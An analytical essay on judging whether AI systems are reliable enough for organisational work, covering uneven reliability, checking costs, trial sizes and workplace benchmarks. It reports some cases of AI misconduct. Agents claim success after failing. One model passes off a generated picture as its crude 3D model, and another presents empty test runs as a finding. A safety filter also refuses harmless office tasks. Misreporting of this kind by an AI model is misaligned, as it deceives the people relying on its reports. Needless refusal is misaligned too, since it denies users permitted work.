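A manager who saw only the benchmark would adopt the AI, and staff who used it for every task would do worse than without it. A user who could see the pylons would use the AI for 43% of tasks and do better than the benchmark suggests. Knowing where an AI is reliable can therefore make it worth having even when its average reliability is too low.

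The difference between the first two rows depends on tasks being spread evenly along the bridge. Developers train most heavily on what customers ask for, so the pylons are probably closer together where most of the traffic is. Users would then encounter the long spans less often than Gans assumes. Some benchmarks also understate performance because their creators deliberately collect hard questions. Gans offers no measurements, so we don't know how much benchmarks overstate AI's performance in ordinary use. Knowing where the weak spots are is an advantage regardless of how tasks are spread or how benchmark questions are chosen.

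Users can find the weak spots only by testing, and Gans also models how fast they learn. In his model, the user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always tests the kind of task they are least sure about. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many ways the tasks can differ. If reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, Gans's formula implies that halving the greatest remaining uncertainty takes about 4 times as many tests when tasks differ in one respect, 16 times as many when they differ in three, and about 1,000 times as many when they differ in nine. Someone who asks an AI about everything may therefore never learn where it fails, though a team that uses it to fill in one standard form may learn this soon.

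Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, although the formula actually gives the minimum speed at which a systematic tester learns. Most users will learn more slowly because they don't seek out the tasks they are least sure about. They avoid the kinds of task on which an AI has failed, so they may never discover that a newer version can do them, a problem Gans calls the abstention trap. The theory assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything, but training experiments by Huan and colleagues showed that a model can lose programming skill while improving at mathematics. Users who judge a new version by what they learned about an old one may therefore also rely on a skill that has declined.

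### Whether rarer mistakes solve the problem

People's poor judgement may matter less as AI improves, because a model that can do nearly everything is hard to give the wrong task. Gans's bridge supports this up to a point. Twice as many pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The longer spans would still make up 80% of the distance, so the AI would be as uneven as before, relative to its average. But relying on it for everything would be worth 0.43 per task, and the error would never exceed what the user can tolerate, so knowing where the pylons are would no longer help.

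This holds only if people keep giving the AI the same kind of work. People are also more willing to give a better model tasks where mistakes do more harm. If the tolerable error halves when the number of pylons doubles, the value of relying on the AI everywhere returns to −0.13, its value before the improvement.

People may also check a model's answers less when it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that checking an answer costs $5 and always reveals a mistake, while a mistake that gets through costs $200. At an error rate of 10%, an unchecked answer costs $20 on average, so it is worth checking. At 2% it costs only $4, so a sensible firm stops checking. Over 1,000 answers, 20 of the better model's mistakes then get through, compared with none of the weaker model's. The firm is still better off, because the mistakes cost $4,000 and the checks would have cost $5,000.

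So checking less can be reasonable, but it is a mistake if the 2% average hides a much higher error rate on one kind of task. If that rate is 30%, each unchecked answer loses $60 on average, and checking would easily pay for itself. But a firm that has stopped checking no longer collects the evidence that would reveal this. Gans adds that employees save effort by handing tasks to an AI, while the employer bears most of the cost of mistakes, so employees will delegate some tasks that the employer would rather they did themselves.

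Consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the brand case and were wrong more often than those without it, which fits the worry that people check an AI's answers less as its mistakes become rarer. But the experiment only compared having an AI with not having one. To test the worry directly, researchers would have to vary an AI's error rate and record how often people check its answers. Until a firm knows how its own staff behave, it can keep checking a small random sample of answers from each kind of task, even after checking every answer is no longer worthwhile.

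## Deciding whether AI is ready for an organisation's work

An organisation can test an AI system before giving it any work, rather than relying on its staff's impressions. People call this checking for "AI readiness", but they also use the phrase for whether the organisation is able to use the system. The first meaning is about whether the system can do the work, for example whether a particular model can process a firm's insurance claims reliably enough. The second depends on the organisation's data, staff and procedures for catching mistakes. It is clearer to use "readiness" only for the system and "preparedness" for the organisation.

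Part of an AI system's failure rate can come from the organisation using it. In one task from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a test by a company that sells office automation, an AI agent has to record a sale to Meridian Corp and notify the right team. The customer database lists three companies called Meridian, the spreadsheet has both an outdated exchange rate and the current one, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The agent can't ask anyone for help. The same agent would probably succeed more often in a company with tidy records and the rule in an obvious place.

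### Choosing and planning by one number

Someone who assumes that AI models have a single general ability will pick the model that ranks highest overall and use it for everything. One such ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that business buyers watch the company's rankings closely. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and may not suit every use.

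When GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that OpenAI had the second-best model on the index. But ten models from five other companies, some tested at several settings, took the top fifteen places on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the index's main test of office work. A firm that needed memos and spreadsheets would have done better to ignore the overall ranking. On Zapier's test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model at human resources work.

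A total also hides differences within one model. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Some weaknesses barely affect the total. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the index in July 2026 with a hallucination rate of 50%. That means when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. This rate has a weight of 5% in version 5.0 of the index, so cutting it from 50% to zero would add only 2.5 points, even though the change would matter far more to a law firm.

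The same assumption distorts how organisations prepare, because managers plan for a universal worker who can take over a share of any job. In a Salesforce survey of 200 heads of human resources, reported in 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), 89% believed that AI agents would help them reassign staff, and they expected to redeploy about 23% of employees. But OECD (2026) compares AI's abilities with the requirements of occupations and concludes that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. Planning for a universal worker can also lead a firm to prepare the wrong thing, as when a builder spends a year tidying customer records but the AI's weakness is reading hand-drawn plans.

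### A process with one weak step

Suppose an insurer handles each claim in five steps: read the form, find the policy, assess photographs of the damage, calculate the payment and write to the customer. An AI system gets the photographs right 60% of the time and each of the other steps right 95% of the time. Its average of 88% overstates how ready it is, because a claim is correct only if all five steps are. If failures are independent, the system handles 49% of claims correctly (0.95⁴ × 0.60).

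Failures may not be independent. If they all fall on the same difficult claims, 60% of claims are handled correctly, and if no claim has two failures, only 40% are. Either way, the result is far below 88%.

Most of the drop comes from having five steps in a row, and little of it from the weak one. A system that did every step correctly 88% of the time would complete 0.88⁵ of the claims, or 53%. The unevenness matters more for what the insurer can do about it. This table gives the share of claims that come out right, assuming that people make no mistakes:

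| Who does the work | Four steps at 95%, one at 60% | All five steps at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| AI does every step | 49% | 53% |
| A person does the weakest step | 81% | 60% |
| A person does the two weakest steps | 86% | 68% |

The uneven system is the better choice for an insurer, but only if the insurer knows which step the system handles poorly.

Even at 81%, nearly one claim in five contains a mistake, and the insurer can't rely on the AI to notice it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Agents also report success when they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, this happened in 72% of an Opus model's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of a Gemini model's. Newer models may report their failures more accurately, but the insurer would have to check.

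### What it costs to find the weak step

A general index is free to look up, and the insurer could use it to decide which models are worth trying. But the insurer couldn't use it to find the weak step, because both systems in the table could have the same total.

A capability profile might help an organisation predict which parts of its work a model will do badly. If a model has a low score for vision, for example, an insurer would suspect that it will have trouble with photographs. Someone first has to work out which abilities each step needs, and the profile still gives only a prediction. Demand ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues predict success less well on unfamiliar kinds of work. A profile also leaves out anything it has no scale for, such as a safety filter that refuses harmless work. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, another model had to step in on 260 of 657 ordinary office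 tasks because the filter had refused part of the task.

A trial on the insurer's own claims would reveal both problems. Twenty past claims are enough to find a step that succeeds only 60% of the time. If the pass mark is 17 out of 20, that step has less than a 2% chance of passing, and a step that succeeds 95% of the time has less than a 2% chance of failing. Three claims would be too few, because the weak step would still succeed on all three 22% of the time.

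Staff grading the trial should check each step separately against a known right answer, because graders in the consultants experiment gave high marks for coherence even to wrong reports written with GPT-4. They should also run some claims more than once, because even leading models can get an easy question right on one try and wrong on the next.

Showing that a system is very reliable takes a much larger trial. If the AI makes no mistakes on 300 claims, the insurer can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. These are rough costs if grading one claim takes half an hour:

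| Method | What the insurer learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Which models are worth trying | Minutes |
| Capability profile | That photographs are a likely weak spot | Perhaps a few days of analysis |
| Trial on 20 claims | That the photograph step fails far too often | 10 hours of grading |
| Trial on 300 claims | Whether the error rate is below about 1% | 150 hours of grading |

A firm can also test too much. If it has 50 kinds of task and 20 candidate models, trying every combination 20 times would produce 20,000 results. Grading them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person. Much of that effort would be wasted, because five benchmark scores can predict most of a model's other scores to within about 5 points.

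If the firm uses published scores to pick three models, it has 3,000 results to grade. If 40 of the 50 kinds of task closely resemble existing benchmarks and mistakes on them do little harm, it can skip those and grade 600 results in 300 hours. It should still test any task where a mistake would be expensive, even if the predicted score is high, because a model predicted to score 95% could easily score 90% and so make twice as many mistakes.

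### Tests built from real work

Published tests of workplace tasks are a compromise between a general index and a private trial. They differ a lot in the tasks they include and in who judges the work.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are expert ratings rather than a test run on models. The OECD introduced them in 2025 after five years of work. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, and each level describes what AI systems at that level can do accurately and consistently, according to the OECD's summary.

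The OECD argues that human abilities change little over time, so the scales will stay useful as AI improves. But the ratings go out of date quickly. *From PISA to AI* (2025) acknowledged that the first ratings already needed updating, with an update planned for early 2026. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has since added an AI Capability Gap Index, which compares AI's abilities with what each occupation requires.

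The ratings are more useful to a government planning its schools than to a firm choosing a product, because they describe AI in general, and the best robot and the best language model are different products.

GDPval consists of tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals from 44 occupations in nine industries. The public set has 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. The model must produce work a professional would hand in, such as a document, spreadsheet or diagram. In Artificial Analysis' version, two models do the same task and a third picks the better result without knowing which model produced it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was at one time the judge.

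The results are Elo ratings. If one competitor's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The second version of the test gives human professionals a rating of 1000. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 1818 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1861 for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval from its index and now marks it as legacy in its list of *AI Model Evaluations*.

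The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. One project asks for an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, and another for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

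The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%.

Artificial Analysis's index now includes three workplace tests. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four projects that each last several weeks, with thousands of files to search. The score combines a checklist with comparisons of analysis and presentation against other models' work. AutomationBench-AA uses Zapier's office workflows, and its score is the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes, or zero if it breaks one of the task's rules, for example by emailing the wrong people. GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. These are the latest results from 2026 for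 the tests with scores:

| Test | Work | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Artificial Analysis's version | 220 professional tasks | An AI model | Claude Opus 5, 1861 (people: 1000) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks in four long projects | Checklist and comparisons | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows | Fixed rules | Gemini 4 Neon, 79.3% |
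| GDP.pdf | 100 questions on long documents | Checklist, all or nothing | 33.2% (September) |

### Why the results differ so much

Claude Fable 5 has an Elo rating of 1818 on GDPval, 818 points above the human rating. According to the Elo formula, the judge should prefer the model's work to a professional's 99% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, its work was as good as the professional's 15.8% of the time.

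Yet Fable 5 came first, Claude Opus 4.8 second and GPT-5.5 third on both tests. On GDPval, Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. Three models are weak evidence on their own, but the matching order is what one would expect given the strong correlations between benchmarks. An organisation needs only the order to choose between models, but to decide whether a model is ready for its work, it needs to know how often the model succeeds, which a correlation doesn't show.

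The difference is partly due to the type of work. Many of the freelance projects involve animation, architecture, music or three-dimensional design, where a model has to see or hear what it has made. GDPval's tasks more often involve documents and spreadsheets.

Acceptance rates also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as human judges did (3.3%). It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a computer-generated picture as a view of its three-dimensional bathroom model, although the model itself was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening the bathroom model in design software, which current AI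 systems are poor at operating. An AI judge may have made GDPval's ratings too generous for similar reasons.

Scoring rules can change the result even more. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of the objectives on AutomationBench-AA but scored 77.8% when tasks in which it broke a rule counted as zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Zapier's own leaderboard is stricter still and counts a task only if everything is right. The best scores there range from 43% for human resources to 68% for marketing and operations. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap on professional workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% but fully passes only 45.9% of tasks. The pass rate would be about the same if each task had three independent parts, each with a 77.4% chance of success (0.774³ is 46%).

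A buyer should choose the rule that fits the consequences of an incomplete job. A nearly finished market report still saves time, but a payment to the wrong recipient may be worse than no payment.

The setup also affects the result. For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore comes from better conditions rather than better models.

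These budgets also show that a success rate doesn't measure savings. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on all 240 projects, its 38 acceptable results would have cost $36,000, or about $950 each. The freelancers' projects were worth $600 on average. The real cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable results.

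A firm also cannot assume that AI will be ready for quick jobs first. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that take people hours.

### Judging breadth without assuming intelligence

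Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They separate three assumptions that often go together. Generality is the aim of doing well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks will always represent what matters. Realism is the belief that a real, hidden ability called intelligence produces the scores.

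Let *f*(*t*) be a model's success on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and let *Q* describe how often each task comes up. Generality is the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn from *Q*. Stability is the same average taken over a fixed list of tasks instead of *Q*. Realism adds the assumption that each *f*(*t*) depends on a few hidden numbers that belong to the model.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" but finds that the three sports require incompatible designs. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without making the other two assumptions. It doesn't show that hidden general abilities don't exist, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate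 that the sports conflict. Huan and colleagues, by contrast, found in an experiment that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved performance in science and programming.

For an organisation, *Q* is its own workload, which makes the definition practical. Suppose 70% of the insurer's claims are routine and 30% are complex, and an AI system gets 98% of the routine claims and 60% of the complex ones right. Its overall success rate is 87%. If a storm makes half of the claims complex, the rate falls to 79% although the AI hasn't changed, and the insurer could not have predicted this drop from any fixed benchmark.

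Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore adopt Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' idea of generality as a clean cut-off in difficulty, but they write the formula for the spread differently, as

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

where ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h* and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model completes. This version doesn't work. A system that completes everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond gets a generality (1/*S*) of 0.31, while one that stops at difficulty 1 gets 3.5, so the weaker system counts as eleven times more general. With the original formula, both have a spread of zero, as they should.

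They also argue that testing on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error by a factor of √*n*. An intermediate step in their proof includes both the error from having few examples of each task and the error from having few kinds of task, but the final formula drops the second, which matters in practice. If success rates vary between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 20 points and a firm can run 1,000 tests, its estimate of overall success has a standard error of about 9 points with 200 examples of each of 5 kinds, compared with about 3 points with 20 examples of each of 50 kinds.

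The strong correlations between benchmarks count against Dhar and colleagues' claim that intelligence tests fail to predict practical performance. Their evidence is charts in which models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But ARC-AGI-1 was one of the five benchmarks that best predicted all the others in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's much larger collection. Like Thomson, Dhar and colleagues point out that overlapping demands could produce correlations without any general intelligence, but a buyer can use a correlation to shortlist models without knowing its cause.

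Their case for measuring reliability directly is stronger, because a buyer with a shortlist still has to find out how often each model will succeed. How much breadth matters depends on the buyer. Dhar and colleagues warn that narrow systems break when tasks change, but an office that fills in the same form every day may be better off with a system that does only that.

### What organisations found when they ran their own tests

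*Introducing AutomationBench* explains that Zapier built the benchmark to decide which models to use inside the company, because existing benchmarks didn't show whether a model could do the work. Results vary by department, and the pattern may not last. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that finance was the hardest area, with agents completing about half as large a share of objectives there as in support and operations. By December, the best strict score was 65% in finance and 46% in support. The two results use different measures and models, so finance may not have overtaken support by as much as they suggest, but the July results would be a poor guide to December's models.

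The developers of Ruby on Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites, tried 17 models on their own programming tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports scores from 65% to 92%. Five of the models also appear in The Decoder's report on the Intelligence Index from July:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Rails tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 84% |
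| Kimi K3 | 57 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 79% |

The order is similar, so the index would have given the developers a reasonable shortlist. But they could not have predicted from it that Fable 5 would fail all three attempts at one task, apparently because the wording resembled a report on a hacking test. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report.

Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, tested models on its own staff's work by the standards it applies to people. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which a researcher gave agents three real tasks and they failed all three. In a larger trial, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected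 the work or sent it back on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing, and it presented the empty runs as a discovery about the models.

Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. The same model produced a badly cluttered graphic when it had to work out Epoch's style from examples.

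These organisations are unusually good at testing software, and Zapier has a commercial interest in automation. Their experience doesn't show how hospitals or town councils choose AI systems, or how often they regret their choices.

Any decision also needs a date for repeating the test. In June 2026 商傳媒 quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who advised organisations to rely on present evidence instead of forecasts and expected agents to improve only slowly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was then 4.17%, and it nearly quadrupled within a month.

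New versions can also get worse at some things. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better overall on AA-Briefcase than GPT-5.6 Sol but presented its work less well. An insurer that has kept its twenty claims and the right answers can check a new version with another ten hours of grading.
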